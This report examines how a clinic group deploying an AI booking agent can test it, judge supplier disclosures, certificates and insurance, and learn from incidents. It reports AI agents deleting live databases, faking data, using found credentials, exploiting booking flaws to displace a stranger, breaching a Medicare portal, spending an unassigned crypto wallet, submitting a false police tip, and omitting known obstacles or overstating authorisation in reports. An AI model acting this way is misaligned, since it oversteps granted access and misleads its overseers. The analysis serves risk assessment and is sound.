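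These figures apply only to the version of the agent that the group tested. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a review. Its list includes new models, modified tools, signs of worse performance and changes in the business. For example, the group might take over a clinic that uses different appointment codes. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time as well, because an agent's reliability can decline unnoticed as the world around it changes.

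IMDA allows a lighter review for minor changes, such as refining the agent's instructions, and a full one for a new model or greater autonomy. However, some models are so sensitive to wording that a seemingly minor edit could greatly change their behaviour. A sensible minimum is to rerun a fixed set of dangerous cases after every change, and to include in that set every case the agent has failed. The group also needs a way to restore the old version if the new one does worse, as ASD's ACSC recommends. With a hosted product, the system provider may be the only one able to do this, so the group should ask about it before signing the contract.

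### What official guidance asks of deployers

None of this guidance binds the clinic group, although some financial firms face binding rules on testing. A court could still use the guidance to help decide what a reasonable deployer would have done. IMDA's framework is the most practical for the group because it addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. To follow it, the group would test whole workflows repeatedly in realistic conditions, release the agent gradually, and keep monitoring and testing it afterwards.

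ASD's ACSC recommends many of the same steps but is much more cautious about where to use agents. It advises organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. Taken literally, this would rule out an agent that reads health records and can cancel cardiology appointments, however well it did in tests. But the same guidance recommends human approval for high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records, so it seems to allow some agents to do riskier work under supervision. The heart patient could cite the restrictions, and the clinic group could cite the advice on human approval. The group's position would be stronger if the agent had handled only routine appointments.

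The agencies also have less faith in testing. They warn that current methods of evaluating agents' security are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, leaving gaps that make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. Their warning is a good reason to limit the booking agent's permissions even after it passes its tests, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests.

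NIST's guidance is more about how to measure. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, including deployers. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST says that automated benchmarks can be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but can't meet every objective. In August it published another draft, which is closer to what the clinic group needs. This one sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

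*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but says it may also apply to deployers. It recommends giving an agent only the access it needs and telling it clearly where its task ends. It also recommends testing these restrictions before deployment, on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. The clinic group should therefore check that the agent can't cancel an urgent follow-up without approval, for example by having a tester pose as an insistent patient while no receptionist is available to approve the change.

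### Records that make a test useful later

For each test, the group needs to record the date, the exact model and version, and the agent's instructions, tools and permissions. In a dispute two years later, the heart patient's lawyers would want to know whether the agent that cancelled the appointment was the same one that passed the tests. A slide that reads "300 tests passed" would be of little use in answering that.

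It should also keep the test cases, along with how it chose them and what results it expected before the tests began. For each run, it should save the agent's messages, the log of its actions, and the diary before and after. If a model graded the results, the group should record how often a person checked the grades and how often that person disagreed with them. The file should end with the decision to launch, including who made it and which known faults they accepted.

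Records of failed runs are as important as records of successful ones. If a tester reruns a case until the agent passes and saves only the last attempt, the record makes the agent look more reliable than it is. IMDA recommends ensuring that nobody can delete failure logs. ASD's ACSC advises preventing agents from writing to logs and having a person review any request to delete them. A group that deletes its test records after twelve months may not have them when a patient sues. In England, a patient normally has three years to sue from the injury or from when they learned of it, and for a child the three years start at 18.

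### When a small deployer can do less

A single practice with 400 requests a month would need two and a half years to receive 12,000. It could reasonably do far fewer tests than the clinic group if it gives the agent less power or checks more of the agent's work. Suppose it lets the agent book new appointments but not cancel existing ones. The agent could still make mistakes, but it couldn't take an urgent appointment away from a heart patient.

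Checking also takes much less time at this scale. The agent would handle about 20 requests each working day, and a receptionist could compare them all with the diary in ten minutes. The same check would be roughly a full-time job at the clinic group. The practice could add an afternoon of tests on its dozen most dangerous cases, including a rejected booking, and ask the system provider for results from other clinics that use the same version with the same diary software.

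A practice's small size does not excuse letting an untested agent cancel urgent follow-ups unsupervised. At one failure in 4,000 requests, the practice would see an error only about once every ten months, but each of its patients would face the same risk as a patient of the larger group. If the practice lacks the resources to test the agent or check its work, it can leave cancellations to the receptionist.

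## Supplier documents, certificates and insurance

A deployer that can't run thousands of tests has to rely partly on tests run by others. The clinic group can read what the developer has published about the model, ask the system provider for its test results, look for a certificate, and find out whether an insurer will cover the agent. Most of this information comes from companies with something to sell, so the group needs to know who checked the agent or model and what they checked.

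### What a system card tells a deployer

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what faults it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is over 200 pages long. The two are the same model with different safeguards. A booking agent would use Fable, the version on general sale, but the main findings about wrong actions come from tests of Mythos.

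Anthropic found the model less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have completed a task. But it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. At the clinic, for example, it might believe a caller who says his wife asked him to move her appointment. Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of the model and found rare cases where the model worked around safety checks or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

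These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions (single responses from the model). If the booking agent needed ten completions per request, it would produce 200,000 a month, and 0.01% of those would be 20. The clinic group can't treat 0.01% as its own rate, because Anthropic's staff do different work and the figure includes only the cases that monitoring caught. But the calculation shows that a rare fault can still matter to a deployer that handles many requests.

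The card's summary reports that the model falsely claims to have finished a task less often than before, but doesn't give the rate. The card describes the model, not the product a system provider builds from it. Its healthcare tests measure how well the model answers medical questions, which reveals little about whether an agent can move an appointment. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

OpenAI also reports mostly comparisons between models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get round controls in simulated workplaces. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The overview doesn't give the number of flags, so a buyer can't tell whether serious misbehaviour was rare or common.

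OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) changed several times in its first month. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI later corrected some health results because it had misconfigured the test. A deployer that relies on a system card should save a dated copy, or it may be unable to show later what the card said at the time.

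Anthropic also reports how often its models appear to recognise tests. A forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the card for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post complains that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

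### What suppliers publish about the agent itself

Companies publish fewer documents about finished agents than about the models inside them. The latest edition of the AI Agent Index, from 2025, surveyed what companies disclose about 30 prominent agents. For only four of these had companies published formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries they tried to fill in, although companies described their products' features in far more detail.

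Some of the missing information may exist. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% had responded by publication, and a supplier may show customers test results that it won't publish. The clinic group should therefore ask its supplier for these results. If the supplier refuses, the group might struggle to explain to a court why it still let the agent cancel cardiology appointments.

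Developers of the underlying models have also become less open. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index's compilers changed some questions between the two years, so the drop may partly reflect a harder test. One of the main gaps was information about what happens after a model's release, which is what deployers most need to know.

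Sales claims need the same scrutiny as test results. A provider that advertises 99% accuracy should be able to show the tests behind the figure. IMDA's working group thought developers shouldn't overstate an agent's reliability and then use sweeping disclaimers to avoid responsibility for it.

Usage instructions explain which jobs a product suits, how to set it up and what people should check. A deployer that ignores them can weaken its legal position. Suppose the provider's manual recommended human approval for urgent cancellations, but the clinic group turned approval off to save time. The patient could use the manual to prove that the danger was known and a precaution was available. Some statutes require suppliers to give deployers this sort of information.

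### When a warning becomes knowledge

Not every deployer learns of a fault when a developer publishes it. A clinic manager who has asked the system provider about known faults could probably leave system cards and research papers unread. The provider would have a much weaker excuse for not reading them, because it builds agents for a living.

A warning is more useful when it is specific. In the working group's hypothetical case about Alice's personal assistant, the provider warns in its terms that the agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions". Any supplier could truthfully write this about any agent, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between two products or identify dangerous requests. At most, it justifies general precautions, such as limiting the agent's permissions.

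Anthropic gives a somewhat more useful warning when it acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, sometimes engaged in "reckless or destructive actions". A buyer who read this would think about what the agent can delete as well as what it might get wrong in conversation.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-6.2 is more specific. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This behaviour is very close to the heart patient's case, in which the diary might have rejected the new booking and the agent failed to mention it. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, so a buyer who looked only at that ranking would have missed the problem.

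A clinic group whose agent ran on GPT-6.2 could have responded to OpenAI's system card by checking the diary whenever the agent reported moving an appointment. If it did nothing, it would struggle to argue that a false report was unforeseeable. But OpenAI published the card on 17 November 2026, so no one could have read it before a call in October. If the provider switched the agent to GPT-6.2 without telling its customers, the group would have had no reason to look at the card, so the contract should require notice of such changes.

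IMDA's working group noted that suppliers of general-purpose agents find it hard to decide which risks to mention, because people use the agents for so many things. This is less of a problem when describing how an agent tends to behave than when predicting what harm it might cause. The group suggests that developers disclose, among other things, how well a model follows instructions, how often it asks for confirmation and whether it games its objectives. A developer can measure all of these without knowing what a customer will use the model for. The provider of a booking agent also knows what customers will use it for, so the provider has little reason to give only a general warning.

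A specific warning can also move liability from the supplier to the deployer. In the English case *Taylor v Rover* (1966), a splinter from a badly hardened chisel injured a worker's eye. The employer had kept the chisel in use after an earlier splinter hurt someone else, and the court held the employer liable but not the company responsible for the hardening. If the system provider warns that the current version sometimes cancels without rebooking, and the clinic group keeps running it unchanged, the provider will argue that the group's decision caused the injury.

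### Who is left with the risk

The working group worried that every company in the chain would rely on disclaimers. The developer disclaims responsibility to the system provider, and the provider does the same to the clinic group, which tells patients on its website that they use the booking agent at their own risk. Each company has described the risk accurately, but the patient, who is least able to reduce it, bears the loss. Some members therefore asked whether disclaimers should stop at some point in the chain.

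The law often restricts attempts to exclude liability for physical injury. In England, a business can't use a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act has the same rule. In *Tunkl v Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had made a patient sign away his right to sue for negligence before admitting him, and California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the document. The clinic group's notice probably wouldn't defeat the heart patient's claim. The deployer therefore tends to bear the risk, which it can't pass on to patients and may have agreed not to pass back to its supplier.

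Businesses can pass financial losses further down the supply chain, because English law lets them exclude liability for those losses if the contract term is reasonable or, in a consumer contract, fair.

The argument for disclosure is that it lets the parties decide who should carry which risk. A clinic group that learns its agent mishandles requests involving two clinics could keep those requests for its receptionists, ask for a lower price or buy insurance. This is a good argument when the disclosure is specific and the buyer can negotiate. It is much weaker when a patient has to accept a page of standard terms to book an eye test, or when the supplier discloses only that anything might happen, because the patient then takes on a risk without learning anything about it.

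### Warranties, caps and indemnities

Three kinds of contract term do most of the work between a deployer and its system provider:

- A warranty is a promise about the product, and the deployer can claim damages if the promise turns out to be false.
- A liability cap limits how much the provider has to pay.
- An indemnity is a promise to reimburse the deployer for certain losses, such as claims by injured patients.

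A provider might warrant that the agent will perform substantially as its documentation describes. If the provider warns in the documentation that the agent makes mistakes, one mistake may not breach the warranty. The clinic group would benefit more from a promise it can check, for example that the agent will report an appointment as moved only when the diary shows the new one. The provider can keep that promise with ordinary software, even though it doesn't control the model.

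Suppose the heart patient wins £500,000 from the clinic group, which pays the provider £60,000 a year. If the contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees, the group can recover at most £60,000 and must pay the other £440,000 itself. If the provider gave an indemnity for patients' claims and the cap doesn't apply to it, the group can recover the full amount, as long as the provider has the money. If the provider is a start-up with only £100,000 in the bank, the group would still be £400,000 short.

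None of these terms reduces what the patient can claim, since a contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it. English law also lets businesses shift the cost between themselves. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man. The man's widow recovered damages from the hire company, which then used its contract to recover the money from the customer. The Court of Appeal enforced the term because it did not affect the widow's rights. A clinic group that signs a provider's standard terms without reading them could likewise have to reimburse the provider for damages paid to a patient.

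The rule also prevents patients from relying on promises in the contract. If the provider warranted to the clinic group that the agent would never cancel before rebooking, the patient normally couldn't sue on that warranty. An English contract can give outsiders the right to enforce it, but commercial contracts usually exclude that right.

Contracts can sometimes undo harm as well as allocate its cost, though they can't undo the harm from a missed heart appointment. The working group gave the example of a company whose agent buys goods and whose staff review the purchases weekly. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week, so that staff can reverse the agent's mistakes when they find them.

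### What certificates prove

A certificate may show that an assessor examined how an organisation manages AI, or that someone tested a particular agent. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers AI management. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, covers agents and combines a review of the supplier's controls with technical tests.

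| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews | Controls on a particular agent, and how it behaves in tests |
| Who pays the assessor | The organisation that wants the certificate | The company that wants the certificate |
| How long it lasts | Three years, with an audit every year | One year, with new tests at least every three months |
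| What it can prove | The organisation had a process for finding and handling AI risks | The tested version performed acceptably in those tests |
| What it can't prove | That any particular agent works | That the agent works with the clinic's diary, settings and patients |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be some evidence that a system provider takes its responsibilities seriously. The clinic group should check the certificate's scope, because it may cover only part of the company. Even a certified provider could record a fault, assess it, assign somebody to fix it and still sell an agent that cancels appointments without rebooking them.

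AIUC-1 is more relevant to the heart patient's problem because it includes tests of whether an agent makes things up or misuses its tools. But the tests cover the supplier's product, not the clinic group's installation of it. The group might have given the agent wider permissions than the tested version had, or connected it to diary software that the testers never saw.

The companies that want certificates choose and pay the assessors, so assessors have a reason to be lenient. Accreditation, in which another body checks the assessor, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. AIUC also arranges insurance for agents that meet its standard. It therefore has a reason to test carefully, since insurers won't keep backing policies that lose money, but also a reason to certify agents, since each one is a potential insurance sale.

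Certificates can go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and announced its successor ten weeks later, on 9 November. A provider that always used the newest model could have adopted Fable 5.1 just after one quarterly test and dropped it before the next, so nobody would have tested the agent on that model. The clinic group should ask which version the assessor tested and compare it with the one answering its patients.

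### Whether insurers will cover an agent

An ordinary liability policy may cover an agent's mistakes because it doesn't mention AI, but insurers have begun to add exclusions. Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and injuries such as defamation when they arise out of generative AI. For some other policies, including professional liability, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion that applies to any use of AI. Not every policy has these exclusions, so the clinic group has to check its own, along with any separate policy for medical malpractice.

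Insurers have two main reasons for caution. The first is that they lack a long record of claims. Suppose an insurer expects the booking agent to cause one £500,000 claim every hundred years. The expected cost is £5,000 a year, before expenses and profit. If the true rate could be ten times higher, the cost could be £50,000 a year, and the insurer will either charge for that uncertainty or refuse the business. Good test records can reduce the uncertainty, and therefore the premium. But 300 tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 1%, so an insurer couldn't set the price from them alone.

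The second reason is that claims could arrive together. Car accidents are mostly unrelated, so an insurer with many customers can predict its yearly losses fairly well. But if thousands of deployers use agents built on the same model, one bad update could cause losses for all of them in the same week. An insurer can respond by limiting how much it will pay for claims involving one model, or how many customers using that model it will cover.

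Some insurers sell AI-specific cover and ask for evidence first. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla assesses a model before offering cover, and the policy can pay if the model's performance later falls well below its original level, for example from 95% correct answers to 85%. This cover suits a deployer worried that an update will make the model perform worse. It might not help the clinic group if its agent had mishandled one urgent cancellation in a hundred from the start, because the agent's performance would not have fallen.

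AIUC ties insurance to its own standard. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, obtained a policy on this basis in early 2026. That policy protects ElevenLabs and may not cover a clinic group that uses its agent.

An insurance policy doesn't prove that an agent is reliable, any more than car insurance proves that somebody drives well. The insurer may have charged enough to cover the risk or capped what it will pay. American federal courts don't accept liability insurance as evidence of whether someone was negligent.

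The insurance application may matter more. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a business must tell its insurer about every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, including what a reasonable search would have revealed. The "ought to know" test is much like constructive knowledge in negligence. If receptionists had noticed missing appointments in March and the clinic group renewed its policy in June without mentioning them, the insurer might reduce the payment or, if the group had deliberately concealed them, refuse to pay. The group would still owe the patient the full £500,000.

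## Incident records and surveys of agents in use

Insurers don't yet have a long record of claims involving agents, but several organisations have published accounts of agents that did damage. Some of these organisations were using an agent in their own work, and others were developers testing their own models. A court could use these accounts to decide what a deployer should have anticipated. Researchers have also asked people who build agents how they test and supervise them, and the answers help to show what is normal practice.

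### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, in what NDTV calls an experiment, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin spent 12 days building an application with Replit's agent, which writes software from instructions in ordinary language. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it could still write to the live database and deleted the data. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, adds that the agent made up data to hide the error.

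The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent was wrong and the restoration had worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and live databases, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

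The freeze was only an instruction and didn't change the agent's permissions. Separating the databases is a much stronger precaution, because an agent that ignores an instruction still can't delete data it can't reach.

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, lost its live database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives an unusually full account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent made by Cursor and running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test version of the company's system when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave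 access to the whole account.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system and had broken its rule against destructive actions nobody had requested. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than a confession because a language model can write a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason led to the action. The record of the deletion request is much better evidence of what happened.

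Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, differs from Crane's on two points. Crane, writing about 30 hours after the deletion, believed that the backups were gone too and that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since recovered all the data, and that customers could already create narrower tokens, though the process didn't make clear which one to choose. Railway also changed its software to give customers 48 hours to undo a deletion requested by a program, as it already did for deletions made on its website.

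PocketOS could have discovered some of this danger earlier. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, concerns another customer who lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee replied that deletions by this route were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. The documentation also warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS would have found it harder to discover how much access its token gave, but a court might well expect a company that other businesses depend on to keep a copy of its data elsewhere.

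Crane also lists earlier complaints about Cursor. In December 2025, for example, a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug after an agent deleted files even though the user had told it to run nothing. Crane cites these complaints to show that Cursor was at fault. If they were easy to find at the time, a rental company could also cite them against PocketOS for continuing to use the product.

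Besides limiting what the booking agent's login can do, the clinic group could keep passwords that give wider access where the agent can't find them. It could also store a daily copy of the diary with a different company, so that losing the original wouldn't mean losing every patient's appointment.

### A stranger's place on a waiting list

In the incident closest to the clinic's, reported in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to book him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it used another flaw to remove a stranger from the list.

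The Australian agency ASD (2026), which published the *Careful adoption* guidance, pointed out that the man hadn't explicitly approved this and that the agent couldn't reverse it. The agent had done what he asked, so a test that checked only whether he had moved up the list would have passed it.

ASD published its notice on 11 August 2026, a day after ABC News reported the case. A clinic group that launched a booking agent after that would find it hard to argue that nobody could foresee an agent taking one patient's slot to satisfy another patient's request. The group could prevent this by having its diary software reject changes to any appointment other than the requesting patient's own. That would also protect the diary from assistants that patients use to contact the clinic.

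### Incidents in developers' own tests

OpenAI began publishing cases of misbehaviour by its agents after some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had published 19 cases by 16 October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

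One breach involved Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June an OpenAI model working on a health research task entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found the breach in August but told the Australian authorities only in September, through a general email address, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had responded.

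In another of OpenAI's cases, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had first refused its request. An automated grader then marked some of the model's answers correct. A clinic group would make a similar mistake if it judged its agent only by how many requests it completed.

On 26 June, a third model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers hadn't given it. Its reasoning log contains a question about whether it had permission, followed by a description of the money as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September. It has since blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all evaluation traffic.

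Anthropic published similar cases on 9 October, and its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups, one of which is submitting sensitive forms on real websites. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, almost 12 weeks after the tip.

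Anthropic described the real-world impact of its cases as minimal, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The police stressed that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". In a separate case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before doing so. This is another reason for the clinic group to enforce approvals with software.

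A deployer's own agent would not necessarily do all of these things. Kanchwala writes in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that OpenAI's first six reports under its new disclosure framework involved unreleased models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies largely blamed the earlier break-ins on operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and on extremely difficult or impossible tasks that led agents to cheat. Moving an eye test appointment is not that difficult. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have lumped such incidents together despite their different causes.

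The delays are more relevant to the clinic group. OpenAI could read its models' logs and reasoning but still took about two months to notice that one had entered a government portal. A clinic group that reads only its agent's closing messages could take much longer to notice a missing appointment.

### What an incident can prove

An incident shows that a kind of failure can happen. Other organisations could have known about it from the date the incident was published, which is often well after it occurred.

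| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | What a deployer could have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | July 2025 | July 2025 | An agent may delete live data against instructions and wrongly say that nobody can restore it |
| PocketOS | April 2026 | April 2026 | An agent may use a more powerful login that it happens to find |
| Gym waiting list | By August 2026 | August 2026 | An agent may cancel one person's place to help another |
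| Medicare portal | June 2026 | September 2026 | An agent may enter a restricted system while doing ordinary research |
| False police tip | July 2026 | October 2026 | An agent may submit a false statement to a real organisation |

If the heart patient called in July 2026, the patient could cite the Replit and PocketOS cases as warnings to the clinic group, but not the Medicare breach, which even OpenAI hadn't yet discovered. The group might reply that accidents with programming tools have little bearing on booking appointments. That objection is fair for many comparisons but weaker here, because the booking agent also had permission to delete live records. The Replit case had also shown that an agent can make false statements about the state of a database.

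### Why incidents can't give a failure rate

Incident records can't show how often agents fail, because they leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. Ten deleted databases would be a rate of one in a thousand over 10,000 runs, but one in a million over 10 million.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts the runs without incidents as well as those with them, which company reports rarely do. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as serious, which makes the rate about one in 120 million.

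The second rate is roughly 2,500 times lower, mainly because Anthropic counted a much broader range of runs. Only about 2% of the 481 million records showed enough signs of internet access to warrant a closer look. The clinic group could also report a lower rate by counting more requests. If its agent loses three urgent follow-ups in a month, that is 0.015% of all 20,000 requests but 0.5% of the 600 urgent cancellations. The 0.5% figure is much more relevant to a heart patient.

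Many failures also go unreported. Deployers have little reason to disclose their mistakes, and they can't report a wrong action that nobody has noticed. Developers decide for themselves what to publish. OpenAI said in a statement, reported in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

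Counting incidents by company can be misleading. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases, took 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have described more cases in enough detail to include, so these counts don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often. The compilers warn that many public descriptions give too little detail to interpret easily.

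OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers a study that documented about 700 cases of misbehaviour, including deleting files and emails without permission. The number of recorded cases could rise because models are getting worse, because more people use them, or because journalists have become more interested.

Incident databases are useful for finding cases and dates, but less reliable for details. The OECD marks its summary of the Replit case as AI-generated and warns that its incident monitor doesn't represent its official views. The entry refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered the data. A patient's lawyer should use the database to find the case, then rely on first-hand accounts from the people involved.

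### How builders test and supervise their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) stud­ies how organisations build and test agents that real people use. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, both carried out between April and November 2025. Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 described systems in full use or in a pilot. Every survey question was optional, so some of the main figures come from far fewer than 86 answers.

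| Practice | Share | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes fewer than 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| The agent takes fewer than 5 steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 |
| People check whether its outputs are correct | 74% | 31 |
| An AI model judges its outputs | 52% | 31 |
| Fixed rules check its outputs | 42% | 31 |
| The team has no set of test cases with expected answers | 75% | 20 interviews |

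The 74% figure is 23 of 31 answers. Even if those 31 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The figure also combines checks during development with checks in live use, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of organisations have someone approve an agent's actions before they take effect.

The 15 teams without a set of test cases relied on user feedback, monitoring in live use, and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system. These methods can reveal problems, but often only after the agent has affected somebody. One team's agent helped clinicians obtain insurance approval, and the team learned of the agent's mistakes only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or patients waiting longer for approval. If the clinic group tested its agent on past requests before launch, it would do more than most of these teams did in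 2025.

Interviewees described stronger precautions. One team's agent could read live systems and write bug reports but couldn't change anything. Three teams ran their agents in a sandbox, where fixed rules checked each change before it reached the live system. Another gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it. Agents that dealt with the public tended to have especially tight restrictions, including fixed sequences of actions and human approval at critical steps.

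The survey reached people who build agents, so it is weaker evidence about organisations that buy them, like the clinic group. The researchers recruited respondents through events and a course at the University of California, Berkeley, a meetup and professional networks. Teams willing to discuss their agents with researchers may also be more careful or more successful than average. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues advise against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

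Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, supported the research with gifts. Some of the researchers worked for two of the donors, IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Companies that sell AI would benefit from evidence that organisations use agents successfully and carefully. But the study also reports unflattering results, such as the lack of test cases, and its interviewers had no connection with the organisations they interviewed.

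Its figures were also a year old by late 2026, and people may have given agents more freedom since then. The share of Claude Code sessions that skip permission checks suggests they have, but it covers only one programming tool, and the earlier study measured something different.

### Would normal precautions have prevented the incidents?

Limiting the number of steps an agent can take was common in 2025 but might not have saved PocketOS's database. The agent only had to find a token and send one request to delete everything, which it could have done well within ten steps. Checking its output afterwards would have been too late. A person who had to approve deletions could have stopped it, but experiments on approval prompts suggest that many people would have approved the deletion.

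Restricting the agents' access would have worked better. The Replit agent couldn't have deleted a live database it had no permission to change, and a token that covered only web addresses wouldn't have let an agent delete PocketOS's data. The teams interviewed used similar restrictions, so builders knew about them and found them practical. But Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues give no survey figures for how many organisations limit an agent's credentials in this way, keep backups with another company or compare an agent's reports with its records.

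The heart patient therefore couldn't use the study to show that most deployers check their agent's reports against the diary, nor could the clinic group use it to show that hardly any do. Custom is only evidence of reasonable care, so the patient could instead argue that the missing precautions would have been easy to take. Replit began separating its customers' databases over a weekend, and Railway made its deletions reversible within days of the PocketOS incident.

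Suppliers made both changes to their own software. A clinic group that uses a hosted product might have to ask its system provider for a similar change and wait for it. The group could still draw up the nightly list of cancelled appointments itself.

American federal courts don't let a claimant prove negligence by showing that the defendant fixed the problem afterwards, partly because allowing this would discourage repairs. The restriction generally doesn't cover repairs made by another company. The patient might therefore be able to use Replit's and Railway's changes to show what was practical, even if the court excluded evidence of the clinic group's own decision to start checking the diary after the injury.

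## Court decisions and enforcement so far

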